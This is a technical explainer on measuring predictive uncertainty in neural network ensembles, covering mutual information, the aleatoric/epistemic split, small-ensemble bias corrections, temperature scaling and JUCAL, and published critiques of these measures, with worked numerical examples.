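Retraining a network after every label takes too long, so users of BALD usually request labels for a whole batch of top-scoring inputs at once, according to *BatchBALD* (2019). This amounts to adding up the inputs' separate scores, which can count the same information twice. For example, two inputs at which the members predict exactly as they do at C would together score 1.84 bits, but their labels can at most reveal which pair of members is right, which is 1 bit of information.

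### Which classes the members disagree about

Mutual information is a sum over classes, so we can ask how much of it each class contributes. By step 1 of the derivation, the contribution of class k is

Iₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ log₂(pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾/p̄ₖ).

Label k's contribution to the mutual information equals its averaged probability multiplied by how much observing it would reduce the uncertainty about which member produced it. At D, class 1 has an averaged probability of 0.72, but observing it would reduce the uncertainty by only 0.104 bits, because all four members consider it quite possible. Class 0 has a probability of 0.28, and observing it would reduce the uncertainty by 0.871 bits, because it would almost rule out the two members that give class 1 a probability of 0.99. The contributions are 0.075 and 0.244 bits, which add up to the 0.319 bits in the table.

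When the members are close together, there is a simple approximation based on their variance. We replace each member's entropy with its second-order Taylor expansion around the averaged prediction. The constant term is the total entropy. The linear term disappears when we average over the members, because their deviations from the mean cancel. The second derivative of −t ln t is −1/t, so the quadratic term subtracts half of each class's variance divided by its mean. In nats, then,

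mutual information ≈ ½ (v₁/p̄₁ + … + v_K/p̄_K),

where vₖ is the variance of the members' probabilities for class k. At B, both classes have a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a mean of 0.5. The approximation is ½ (0.005 + 0.005) = 0.005 nats, or 0.00721 bits, and the exact value is 0.00723. At C, where the members are far apart, the approximation gives 0.693 bits instead of 0.919.

Dividing by the mean gives a spread of a given size more weight when the class is improbable. Members at 0.90 and 1.00 are as far apart as the members at B, but their mutual information is 0.052 bits, about seven times as high.

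*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) uses each term of this sum, ½ vₖ/p̄ₖ, as a score for its class. (The paper computes the variance by dividing by one less than the number of predictions, which makes the score a third larger with four members but only 3% larger with thirty.) The scores are meant for cases where some mistakes are much worse than others, since a single number can't show whether a model is uncertain between two harmless classes or between a harmless and a dangerous one.

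Bootstrap-LV, an older active learning method by Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, uses the same score for two classes, up to a constant factor. It divides the variance of the members' probabilities by the mean probability of the minority class. Melville and colleagues compared this score with the exact Jensen-Shannon divergence on 12 two-class data sets. The divergence led to a significantly lower squared error on nine of them and a higher one on two, though most differences were under 3%.

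The main test of the new scores concerns diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can threaten sight. Toure and Stephens pooled 39,970 photographs of retinas, sorted into four grades of severity. Patients in the upper two grades need treatment. For each photograph, a Bayesian network made 30 predictions, each with weights drawn from an approximate posterior. The photographs with the highest uncertainty scores then went to a human, and the network graded the rest. The dangerous error is to place a patient who needs treatment in one of the two lower grades. The table gives the share of such errors among the network-graded photographs of patients who need treatment.

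| Score | Network grades 80% of photographs | Average over all shares |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 40.1% | 60.4% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 43.6% |
| Larger per-class score of the two upper grades | 30.2% | 28.5% |

The per-class score has an advantage because it is built on knowing which grades matter, but that can't be the whole explanation. Toure and Stephens also computed a separate mutual information for each of the two upper grades against all other grades and added the two. This score is built on the same knowledge, but it averaged 45.2%, slightly worse than ordinary mutual information.

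The gain depends heavily on how the network produces its predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout, the per-class score and mutual information averaged almost the same, at 41.9% and 42.5%. A more elaborate score did much better, at 19.7%. This score is high only if probability moves back and forth between a lower and an upper grade from one prediction to the next. It was also the best score for an ensemble of five networks (22.3%), but in the main test it averaged 41.6%. So there is good evidence that looking at individual classes can help, but not that any one of these formulas is the right one.

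The per-class score is also a doubtful measure of a class's share of the mutual information when that class is rare. Over the whole test set, the sum of the scores had a correlation of 0.988 with the exact mutual information. But if one member in a hundred is certain of class 1 and all others are certain of class 0, the exact mutual information is 0.056 nats, while the scores sum to 0.5. With four or more classes, the sum can exceed ln K, the largest value mutual information can take.

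Toure and Stephens consider it a strength that their score, unlike the exact contribution Iₖ, doesn't vanish for rare classes. But Iₖ vanishes for good reason, since the informative label would hardly ever occur. A doctor may still prefer the larger score, because missing a rare and severe case is so harmful. The score is then justified as a weighting by importance, not by its link to mutual information. The comparison of ten scores didn't include Iₖ, so we don't know how well it would have done.

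To detect inputs where the approximation is poor, Toure and Stephens check how skewed the members' probabilities are, since skewness determines the next term of the expansion. By their threshold, the approximation was reliable for more than 94% of the photographs with a lower grade but only 63% of those with the most severe grade. However, the check can miss large errors. At C, the predictions lie symmetrically around their mean, so the skewness is zero, yet the approximation leaves out a quarter of the mutual information.

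### The aleatoric and epistemic reading

We can also ask how much knowing the right member would tell us about the label. Our uncertainty about the label is the total entropy before we know which member is right. Learning this would leave us with the entropy of that member's prediction, which on average is the average member entropy. Knowing the right member would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.081 bits at C, but only from 1 bit to 0.993 bits at B.

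The usual names for the two parts come from Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) and an earlier version from the same year, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*. They called the uncertainty that remains when the network's weights are known aleatoric, and the part that disappears epistemic. They also pointed out that the epistemic part equals the expected information gain in active learning. The algebra was already known, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) calls it a classical result of information theory. With the new names, it became the standard way to split uncertainty in deep learning. Gillis and Trappenberg list active learning, selective prediction and the detection of unfamiliar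 inputs among its uses.

Depeweg and colleagues studied regression, using Bayesian neural networks that take an extra random input to represent noise. In one experiment, they drew 750 training points from three clusters, with noise that varied with the input. The epistemic part of the entropy was high between the clusters, where data were scarce, but total entropy did not distinguish these regions.

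They then let the network choose its own training points in three artificial problems. In two of them, choosing by the epistemic part gave a higher test log-likelihood after 150 rounds than choosing by total entropy (−1.79 against −1.92, and 1.18 against 0.57). In the third, the two did about equally well (−2.04 against −2.06) because both quantities rose and fell together. The split also depended on how they approximated the posterior. One setting of their method gave results similar to those of a much more accurate Markov chain sampler, but two others did not.

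The names work well for the two coins from the beginning. Before the first toss of the workshop coin, its total entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy over all its possible biases is 0.721 bits, so the other 0.279 bits are epistemic. For the fair coin, the epistemic part is 0. If the workshop coin then lands heads in 90 of 100 tosses, its total entropy falls to 0.493 bits and the epistemic part to 0.007 bits, so almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the randomness of the toss itself.

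The workshop coin satisfies two assumptions that an ensemble may not. The first is that the second-order distribution is a real posterior. For the coin, it comes from applying Bayes' rule to a prior based on how the workshop actually makes its coins. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls mutual information "a fundamentally Bayesian object", because it only makes sense if the parameters are random. The members of an ensemble would therefore have to be draws from a posterior. If they are near-copies for some other reason, such as a training procedure that always ends in the same place, their mutual information will be close to 0 even where there are no data.

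The other assumption is that the true class probabilities are among the candidates. If both assumptions hold, they are in effect one more draw from the same distribution as the members, so their entropy is on average the same as the members' entropy. This justifies calling average member entropy a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, though it is still only an expected value. If one of the members at D is right, the aleatoric uncertainty there is either 0.993 or 0.081 bits, not the average of 0.537.

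Shaker and Hüllermeier distinguish between not knowing which candidate model is best and not knowing whether the candidates include the true model. They count both as epistemic uncertainty, but mutual information covers only the first, because it averages only over the candidates. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a learner considers only two biases, 0.4 and 0.6. After enough tosses, the learner will be practically certain that the bias is 0.6. Mutual information is then close to 0, and average member entropy is close to 0.971 bits, about twice the true aleatoric uncertainty of 0.469 bits. The learner's mistake therefore looks like randomness in the coin, and more tosses won't correct it.

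## Estimating these quantities from a few members

The values for A to D are calculated as if the four members were the whole second-order distribution. If the members are only a sample from it, these values are estimates. Wimmer and colleagues expect the usual five to ten members to miss the rarer predictions, which mainly affects the epistemic part.

### Why mutual information comes out too low

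Suppose the M members are independent draws from a fixed second-order distribution. This distribution need not be a posterior, so the members can be networks that differ only in their random seeds. Let q be the average prediction of infinitely many such members, and let I be the mutual information between the label and the member in that infinite ensemble.

1. Average member entropy is an ordinary average over the draws, so its expected value is correct for any M.
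2. The expected value of the averaged prediction p̄ is q. But entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of H(p̄) is at most H(q). Total entropy is too low on average.
3. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it is too low by the same amount. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give this amount exactly. It is the expected value of D(p̄‖q).
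4. When p̄ is close to q, the divergence is about half the sum of (p̄ₖ − qₖ)²/qₖ, in nats. The variance of an average of M independent draws is 1/M times the variance vₖ of a single draw, so the expected divergence is about 1/M times ½ (v₁/q₁ + … + v_K/q_K). That sum is the earlier approximation to the mutual information.

The mutual information estimated from M members is therefore about (1 − 1/M) I on average, which is 50% too low with two members, 20% too low with five and 10% too low with ten. As long as the approximation holds, the factor is the same at every input, so it doesn't change which inputs rank highest.

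Vote entropy has a similar bias. A vote is a list with a 1 for one class and 0 elsewhere, so the variance for class k is qₖ(1 − qₖ), where qₖ is now the share of all possible members that would vote for k. Step 4 gives a shortfall of (K − 1)/(2M) nats, which *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) also derives for counts in general. The Miller-Madow correction adds this amount to the estimate. Since we may not know how many classes could receive votes, the version in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) replaces K with the number of classes that received at least one. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applies this version to five sampled answers from a language model. The correction is 0.1 nats (0.144 bits) if there are two distinct answers and reaches its maximum of 0.4 nats if all five differ.

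### A population with two camps

We can check these formulas on a population in which half of all possible members are certain of class 1 and the other half are certain of class 0. The true vote entropy and mutual information are both 1 bit. Five members drawn from this population split 5-0 with probability 2/32, 4-1 with probability 10/32 and 3-2 with probability 20/32. Their expected vote entropy is

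(2/32) × 0 + (10/32) × 0.722 + (20/32) × 0.971 = 0.832 bits.

The factor 1 − 1/M predicts 0.8, which is close, even though the members here disagree as much as possible. The table also shows the average result of two corrections.

| Members | Expected vote entropy | 1 − 1/M | After Miller-Madow | After jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.680 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.968 | 1.040 |
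| 10 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.995 | 1.007 |

The jackknife, which Christensen and colleagues use for mutual information, estimates the bias by leaving out one member at a time. If H₋ₘ is the entropy of the averaged prediction without member m, the corrected total entropy is

M × H(p̄) − (M − 1) × (average of the H₋ₘ).

If the bias is proportional to 1/M, the jackknife removes it. Average member entropy needs no correction, so we subtract it from the corrected entropy of the average prediction to get the mutual information. This reuses the predictions the members have already made. When Christensen and colleagues applied the jackknife to image classifiers, the average mutual information stayed almost the same as M changed, except when there were fewer members than classes.

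The correction can be wrong at a single input. At C it gives a total entropy of 1.235 bits, although two classes allow at most 1 bit. In the two-camp population, one in sixteen five-member ensembles is unanimous. Its vote entropy is 0, and both corrections leave it at 0 because the sample contains no members of the other camp. The corrections are more useful for averages over many inputs than for decisions about a single input.

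The first-order formula fails when there are many classes and few members. For a thousand classes and five members, (K − 1)/(2M) is about 100 nats, while the largest possible entropy is 6.9 nats. Counting only the classes that received votes limits the correction to 0.4 nats, which may be far too little.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) shows that mutual information estimated from paired counts of two categorical variables is too high on average, because the entropy of the pairs is underestimated the most and is subtracted. The bias has the opposite sign in an ensemble, where we know each member's probabilities exactly and underestimate only total entropy. Applying the correction for counts would therefore lower an estimate that is already too low. Even for counts, this type of correction can fail badly. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic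 Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), where few samples coincided, it pushed some estimates below −3 bits.

A small ensemble also limits how much of a low total entropy can be mutual information. For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that the mutual information at a given total entropy is largest when at most one member is uncertain. They conjecture the same for more classes. Suppose the averaged prediction of five members is 0.99, which gives a total entropy of 0.081 bits. The mutual information is largest when four members predict 1 and one predicts 0.95, and it is then 0.024 bits, or 29% of the total. With a hundred members, 99 could be certain of one class and the last certain of the other, and all 0.081 bits would be mutual information. So when the averaged prediction of five members is confident, most of the total entropy will count as aleatoric, whatever the true split between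 aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### How temperature moves the split

Adding members won't fix the estimates if the members' probabilities are too confident or not confident enough. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T before the softmax is applied. A T above 1 makes a member's predictions less confident and a T below 1 makes them more confident, without changing its top class. Engineers choose T on held-out data, usually by minimising the log loss, to correct the overconfidence common in modern networks.

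With two classes, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/T. At C, the confident predictions have odds of 99 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of these odds, giving 9.95 to 1, or a probability of 0.909. The members at 0.01 move to 0.091. The averaged prediction is still one half, so total entropy stays at 1 bit, but average member entropy rises from 0.081 to 0.441 bits and mutual information falls from 0.919 to 0.559 bits. The scaling changes no member's vote and adds no information about the input.

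At very high temperatures, every prediction approaches the uniform distribution and mutual information approaches 0. At very low temperatures, each network puts nearly all its probability on one class, and mutual information approaches the vote entropy, which is 1 bit at both B and C. The epistemic share of uncertainty therefore depends on how confident the training procedure made the networks.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

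Temperature scaling can be applied to an ensemble before or after averaging. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) scale the logits before averaging, with either a separate temperature for each member or a shared one chosen to suit the averaged prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes the alternative, pool-then-calibrate, which averages first and then applies one temperature to the result.

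The order of scaling and averaging matters because softmax is not linear. With T = 2 at D, scaling first gives 0.692, while averaging first gives 0.616. At A, where the members nearly agree, both orders give 0.538. Scaling first can even change the predicted class, which a temperature applied to the average can't do. For example, three members at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 average 0.57, but scaling each with a temperature of 1/4 first lowers the average to 0.44, because the two members below one half become much more confident.

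The temperatures that are best for each member are also not the best for the ensemble. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, start from the fact that the averaged prediction can't give its top class more probability than the members give their own top classes on average. At C, each member gives its top class 0.99, but the average gives neither class more than 0.5. If the members are calibrated, so that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. Averaging lowers confidence wherever members disagree on the top class, but it usually raises accuracy, which makes the averaged prediction underconfident. Wu and Gales prove, under a condition on where the members are calibrated, that an ensemble can't have calibrated members, a calibrated average and higher accuracy than its members all at once.

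Whether temperature scaling comes before or after averaging seems to matter little for the quality of the averaged prediction. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that a shared temperature performs about equally well in either order, and *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found small differences in log loss that mostly favoured scaling first.

Applying a temperature to the average changes total entropy but leaves the members as they were, so subtracting their average entropy from the total no longer gives a mutual information. At A, a temperature of 1/2 lowers total entropy to 0.937 bits, and subtracting the average member entropy of 0.982 bits would give −0.045 bits.

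### JUCAL: separate scalings for the two parts

A single temperature makes all predictions more confident or all less confident. This can't help an ensemble whose members are too unsure individually but also too similar to one another. *JUCAL* uses two constants, c₁ for the members' own confidence and c₂ for their disagreement. If fₘ is the list of logits from member m and f̄ is the average of these lists, the new logits are

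[f̄ + c₂ (fₘ − f̄)] / c₁.

The method then applies softmax to each member's new logits and averages the results. With c₂ = 1, this is ordinary temperature scaling before averaging. To choose the constants, the method computes the log loss of the averaged prediction on a validation set for a coarse grid of pairs, then searches a finer grid within 20% of the best pair.

The second constant has little effect where the members agree. If we set c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the averaged prediction at A falls only from 0.575 to 0.574, and mutual information rises only from 0.002 to 0.007 bits. The ensemble becomes much less sure at D, where the averaged prediction falls from 0.720 to 0.534 and mutual information rises from 0.319 to 0.810 bits.

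The main tests use stored predictions from fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks. A greedy procedure builds each ensemble in 5 or 50 picks, each time choosing the model that most reduces validation log loss. The table gives test log loss in nats (lower is better) for models fine-tuned on all the training data. "One temperature" means pool-then-calibrate.

| Task (classes) | 5 picks, one temperature | 5 picks, JUCAL | 50 picks, one temperature | 50 picks, JUCAL |
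|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (14) | 0.0348 | 0.0290 | 0.0331 | 0.0288 |
| News (4) | 0.1618 | 0.1479 | 0.1510 | 0.1423 |
| SST-2 (2) | 0.1208 | 0.1143 | 0.1130 | 0.1090 |
| SetFit (3) | 0.5431 | 0.4965 | 0.5309 | 0.4972 |
| Tweet (3) | 0.5012 | 0.4772 | 0.4758 | 0.4680 |
| IMDB (2) | 0.1018 | 0.1005 | 0.1042 | 0.0983 |

The second constant lowers the loss in every row, by 1% to 17%. It also improves the order in which the ensemble would refuse inputs, though not on IMDB. On SetFit with five picks, accuracy on the inputs the ensemble keeps, averaged over all possible refusal rates, rises from 89.2% to 92.4%, while a single temperature after averaging leaves it at 89.2%. Fitting took less than 13 minutes on an ordinary processor, even with 112,000 validation examples.

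The paper also presents five picks with JUCAL as a replacement for 50 picks with one temperature that needs less compute. The evidence for this is weaker. The smaller ensemble has lower log loss on four of the six tasks in the table, but on only one of the six when the models were fine-tuned on a tenth of the data. With 50 picks and a tenth of the data, JUCAL brings no gain on Tweet or IMDB.

A better log loss also doesn't prove that the new split is right, because log loss depends only on the labels and the averaged prediction, and many sets of members have the same average. Fitting c₁ and c₂ separately relies on the assumption that the same two constants suit every input. The new split does have some independent support. With 50 picks, the mutual information after fitting was lower on all six tasks for models trained on all the data than for models trained on a tenth of it. With five picks,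 this held on five tasks.

### Unequal weights and correlated members

The greedy procedure can pick a model more than once. The DBpedia pool had only 25 models, so 50 picks must include repeats. A model picked three times has a weight of 3/50. Wu and Gales also use unequal weights, which they fit by likelihood, to combine networks of different designs.

The split still holds with weights w₁, …, w_M that sum to 1, if we use them for both the averaged prediction and the average member entropy. Mutual information is then the weighted average of the divergences D(p⁽ᵐ⁾‖p̄), and its upper limit is the entropy of the weights instead of log₂ M. At C, if member 1 has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the averaged prediction becomes 0.206 and mutual information falls from 0.919 to 0.653 bits, although the four predictions are unchanged.

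Unequal weights increase the small-sample bias. If we fix the weights in advance, the variance of the average is proportional to w₁² + … + w_M², and this sum replaces 1/M in the bias factor. For the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.52, so the four members estimate mutual information about as well as two equally weighted members.

Correlation between members lowers the expected mutual information, and adding members doesn't recover the loss. Suppose a share r of the variance in the possible predictions is common to all members of an ensemble, for example because they train on the same data. This share doesn't produce disagreement, so the expected mutual information is about (1 − r)(1 − 1/M) I. With r = 0.3, it is 56% of I for five members and never more than 70%. The same applies to Monte Carlo dropout, however many passes we run.

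*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measured how much uncertainty an ensemble misses when its members share the same training data. Jain and Bates trained a separate ensemble on each of several randomly reweighted versions of a data set, and split the mutual information into a seed part, from the random seeds, and a data part, from the differences between versions. Over four tasks, the data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part, so an ordinary deep ensemble would miss roughly 17% to 35% of the sum. The true share is probably somewhat smaller. With only ten networks per version (four in one task), the seeds still cause some of the difference between the versions' averages, which inflates the data part.

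The loss from correlation also depends on the measure. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) describes an alternative that averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence over all M(M − 1) ordered pairs of different members. If the members are independent, this average has no small-sample bias, because each pair consists of two independent draws. It still doesn't measure anything that all members have in common.

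### Why a threshold does not carry over

The logarithm base matters for total entropy as it does for vote entropy. With two classes, an ensemble that rejects inputs whose total entropy exceeds 0.5 will reject averaged probabilities between 0.11 and 0.89 if entropy is measured in bits, but only those between 0.20 and 0.80 if it is measured in nats.

Changing the number of members can change whether an ensemble refuses an input, even if the distribution of predictions stays the same. If the mutual information of infinitely many members at an input is 0.35 bits, five members will give about 0.28 on average and ten about 0.315. If the ensemble refuses inputs above 0.3 bits, going from five members to ten will typically make it refuse this one.

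Dividing entropy by log K removes the dependence on the logarithm's base but doesn't make tasks with different numbers of classes comparable. When two classes each have probability 0.5, the result is 1 if there are only two classes and 0.10 if there are a thousand, even though the best guess has a 50% chance of being right in both cases.

Refusing a fixed share of inputs, such as the most uncertain tenth, avoids the problem of units. But a new temperature applied before averaging, new weights or a different c₂ can reorder the inputs and change which ones are refused.

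## Objections to the split, and the measures proposed instead

The errors discussed so far come from having too few members, or members with badly scaled probabilities. Wimmer and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that total entropy, average member entropy and mutual information are the wrong measures even if we know the second-order distribution exactly.

### Six axioms

Their argument starts from six properties that, in their view, measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have:

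- A0: No measure is ever negative.
- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the second-order distribution puts all its weight on one list of class probabilities.
- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the second-order distribution is uniform.
- A3: Epistemic and total uncertainty do not fall under a mean-preserving spread.
- A4: Aleatoric and total uncertainty do not fall if the second-order distribution keeps its shape but its mean moves closer to the uniform prediction.
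- A5: Epistemic uncertainty stays the same if the second-order distribution moves without changing its shape.

A mean-preserving spread replaces each possible value with a random one whose average is the original value. For example, a candidate probability of 0.5 might become 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. A3 and A4 also have strict versions, in which the uncertainty must rise.

The three entropies satisfy A0 and A1. Wimmer and colleagues claim that the entropies violate A2, A3 and A5, but one of their arguments is mistaken.

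### Ignorance and conflict

Suppose a second workshop makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins, equally often. Before the first toss, a coin from this workshop has a total entropy of 1 bit, the same as one from the earlier workshop, whose coins could have any bias. The whole bit is mutual information for the new coin, whereas the earlier coin had 0.28 bits of mutual information and 0.72 bits of average member entropy.

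Mutual information is higher when a coin is known to always land on the same side, with either side equally likely, than when its bias is uniformly distributed. Wimmer and colleagues think this is the wrong way round, because a uniform distribution over the biases is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, while someone who knows that a coin always lands on the same side knows quite a lot about it. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidate models, not ignorance.

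The numbers are right, so mutual information does violate A2. It measures how much we would learn about the coin from the next toss. There is more to learn about the earlier coin, but each toss reveals less of it. One toss of the new coin reveals everything about it, and mutual information drops to 0. One toss of the earlier coin only lowers mutual information from 0.279 to 0.197 bits.

However, A2 is a doubtful standard, because it contradicts the strict version of A3. Suppose the coin from the earlier workshop is tossed once, then swapped for a two-headed coin if it lands heads and a two-tailed coin if it lands tails. A coin with bias 0.3 becomes a coin with bias 1 in 30% of cases and bias 0 otherwise, so the average bias is still 0.3. The same holds for every other bias, so the swap is a mean-preserving spread, and it turns the uniform distribution into an even split between 0 and 1. No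 measure can satisfy both axioms, because strict A3 requires the split to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, and A2 requires the uniform distribution to have the most.

*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), a paper on distance-based measures, gives a later list of axioms that avoids the contradiction. Under these axioms, only total uncertainty must be highest for the uniform distribution, and only epistemic uncertainty must grow with the spread.

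Others doubt that axioms are the right test. Franc and Paplhám, who study classifiers that may abstain, argue that these axioms may not fit the task the measure is used for. *JUCAL* makes the related point that the ranking of two very uncertain states rarely matters. This is true for a classifier that would decline to predict in both cases. The ranking does matter in active learning, but there the high score of the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed is an advantage, because one toss shows which it is.

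### Spreads and shifts

Total entropy depends only on the averaged prediction, so a mean-preserving spread leaves it unchanged. Wimmer and colleagues are therefore right that it violates the strict version of A3. They concede that one could defend leaving it unchanged, since the next toss of a coin from either workshop is equally hard to predict.

They also claim that mutual information violates A3, and this is wrong. Concavity proves the opposite:

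1. A mean-preserving spread doesn't change the averaged prediction, so total entropy stays the same.
2. The spread replaces each candidate p with random values whose average is p. By Jensen's inequality, the average entropy of these values is at most H(p), so average member entropy can't rise.
3. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it can't fall. Because entropy is strictly concave, it rises unless the spread changes nothing.

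The paper's only example goes from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution. This changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it is not a mean-preserving spread. Mutual information rises anyway, from 0.242 to 0.279 bits.

Later work by Toure and Stephens repeats the mistaken claim and presents it as a difference between mutual information and the sum of their per-class scores, which satisfies A3. A table in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, by Gillis and colleagues, correctly lists A3 as satisfied but wrongly lists A5 as satisfied too.

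Wimmer and colleagues show the violation of A5 with two uniform distributions of the same width, one from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other from 0.45 to 0.85. They report a mutual information of 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 for the second. Integrating the entropy gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the violation is real but much smaller than they report. It is larger near probabilities of 0 and 1, as the earlier comparison between B and members at 0.90 and 1.00 shows.

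Whether this is a fault depends on the loss. Mutual information is an expected regret in log loss, which penalizes an error of a given size more heavily when the true probability is near 0 or 1. Requiring A5 therefore amounts to requiring a different loss.

Gillis and colleagues list A4 as violated by the entropies, and with three classes it can fail even for a single prediction. Wimmer and colleagues measure closeness to the uniform prediction by the sum of absolute differences. By that measure, (0.50, 0.50, 0) is closer to uniform than (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), at a distance of 0.667 against 0.693, but its entropy is lower, at 1 bit against 1.224. The violation results from the axiom's choice of distance. If we instead measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform prediction, a closer prediction always has a higher entropy, because entropy is log₂ K minus that divergence.

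### Should the parts add up?

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. They argue that a learner that has seen no data should have the highest possible value of both total and epistemic uncertainty. If the two maximums are equal, additivity makes aleatoric uncertainty 0, even though the coin may be fair, with a true aleatoric uncertainty of 1 bit. They suggest treating the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. This bound would rise towards the true value as the learner collects data.

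This argument is valid, but it applies to ideal measures that satisfy A2. Mutual information starts at 0.28 bits for the first workshop's coin, not at 1, so the sum holds. However, average member entropy starts at 0.72 bits whatever the coin's actual bias, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the coin's true entropy. The estimate has to rise to 1 bit if the coin turns out to be fair, and fall to 0.469 bits if its bias turns out to be 0.9.

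### How the entropies behaved in experiments

Wimmer and colleagues tested the measures on image classifiers. They produced ten members either with a deep ensemble or with a Laplace approximation, which trains a single network, fits a Gaussian distribution around its weights and draws ten sets of weights from it. They varied the amount of training data and, separately, the resolution of the images. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the test images and divided by the largest possible entropy. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and each has ten classes.

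| Members | Condition | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 1% of training data | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 2% of training data | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | all training data | 0.048 | 0.071 |
| MNIST, Laplace | 1% of training data | 0.009 | 0.766 |
| MNIST, Laplace | all training data | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| MNIST, deep ensemble | 10% resolution | 0.529 | 0.012 |
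| MNIST, Laplace | 10% resolution | 0.386 | 0.313 |

More training data doesn't make the images clearer, so the researchers expected the aleatoric part, measured by average member entropy, to approach its true value from below. Instead, it started high and fell in three of the four combinations of data set and method. For the ensemble on CIFAR-10, it fell by more than 90%. Networks trained on 1% of the data make low-confidence predictions, and the split counts that low confidence as aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information even rose when the data doubled from 1% to 2%. The Laplace approximation on MNIST came closest to what they expected.

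When the digits were reduced to 10% resolution, or 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but the ensemble's mutual information stayed near zero. Wimmer and colleagues had expected it to rise somewhat. This is weaker evidence against the measure, because a full training set of such small images may leave little more to learn about them.

The last set of tests used classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, and tried them on near-squares and random polygons. Near-squares are ambiguous, so they should mainly raise the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, while polygons are unfamiliar and should raise the epistemic part. The ensemble's results were roughly as expected for near-squares, but both parts rose for polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all the added uncertainty was epistemic in both cases.

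These results are a good reason to distrust the split in practice, but they don't show that the formulas are at fault. For tiny digits, the share of uncertainty that the same formulas attribute to disagreement is 2% with one set of members and 45% with the other. Any other measure of disagreement would start from the same members. We also can't tell from the experiments whether the violations of the axioms contributed to the odd results.

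### Several quantities under two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the trouble to the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", which researchers apply to several different quantities. They define a model's irreducible uncertainty as the entropy of the prediction it would make after training on unlimited data, and its reducible uncertainty as its current total entropy minus the irreducible part.

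In their account, "aleatoric uncertainty" may refer to this irreducible entropy, the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation labels, or the average member entropy. These can differ greatly. When a model estimates a fair coin's bias from tosses, its entropy can approach zero while the entropy of the training data grows by 1 bit with every toss. For the earlier learner, who considers only two biases for a coin, both wrong, the irreducible entropy is about twice the entropy of the real labels. "Epistemic uncertainty" may similarly refer to the reducible entropy, the entropy of the model's parameters, or the mutual information.

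On this view, average member entropy estimates the irreducible entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that it is the best estimate by expected squared error, given the model's current distribution over the parameters it would converge to. This follows because the mean of a random quantity is the number with the smallest expected squared distance from it. Mutual information is then the best estimate of the reducible entropy. The errors in the two estimates are equal and opposite, so if average member entropy is 0.2 bits too high, mutual information is 0.2 bits too low.

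The best estimate can still be inaccurate, and they point to earlier work in which estimates from Bayesian deep learning were far from the entropy changes that actually occurred with more data. Their account answers part of Wimmer and colleagues' criticism, since nobody should expect an estimate to equal the true aleatoric uncertainty. It also means mutual information can't define epistemic uncertainty.

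### Comparing the members with one another

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object to the averaged prediction. Mutual information compares each member with this average as if the average were the truth, although possibly no candidate model makes that prediction. At C, for example, the average is 0.5 and every member is at 0.01 or 0.99. They compare the members with one another instead:

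K_pair = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ D(p⁽ⁱ⁾‖p⁽ʲ⁾).

The proposed replacement for mutual information is the average KL divergence between pairs of members. It equals the expected extra log loss when one randomly chosen member makes the prediction and another gives the true class probabilities. It is also the mutual information plus the average of D(p̄‖p⁽ʲ⁾), so it is never smaller than the mutual information. The aleatoric part is still the average member entropy, and the new total is that entropy plus the pairwise divergence.

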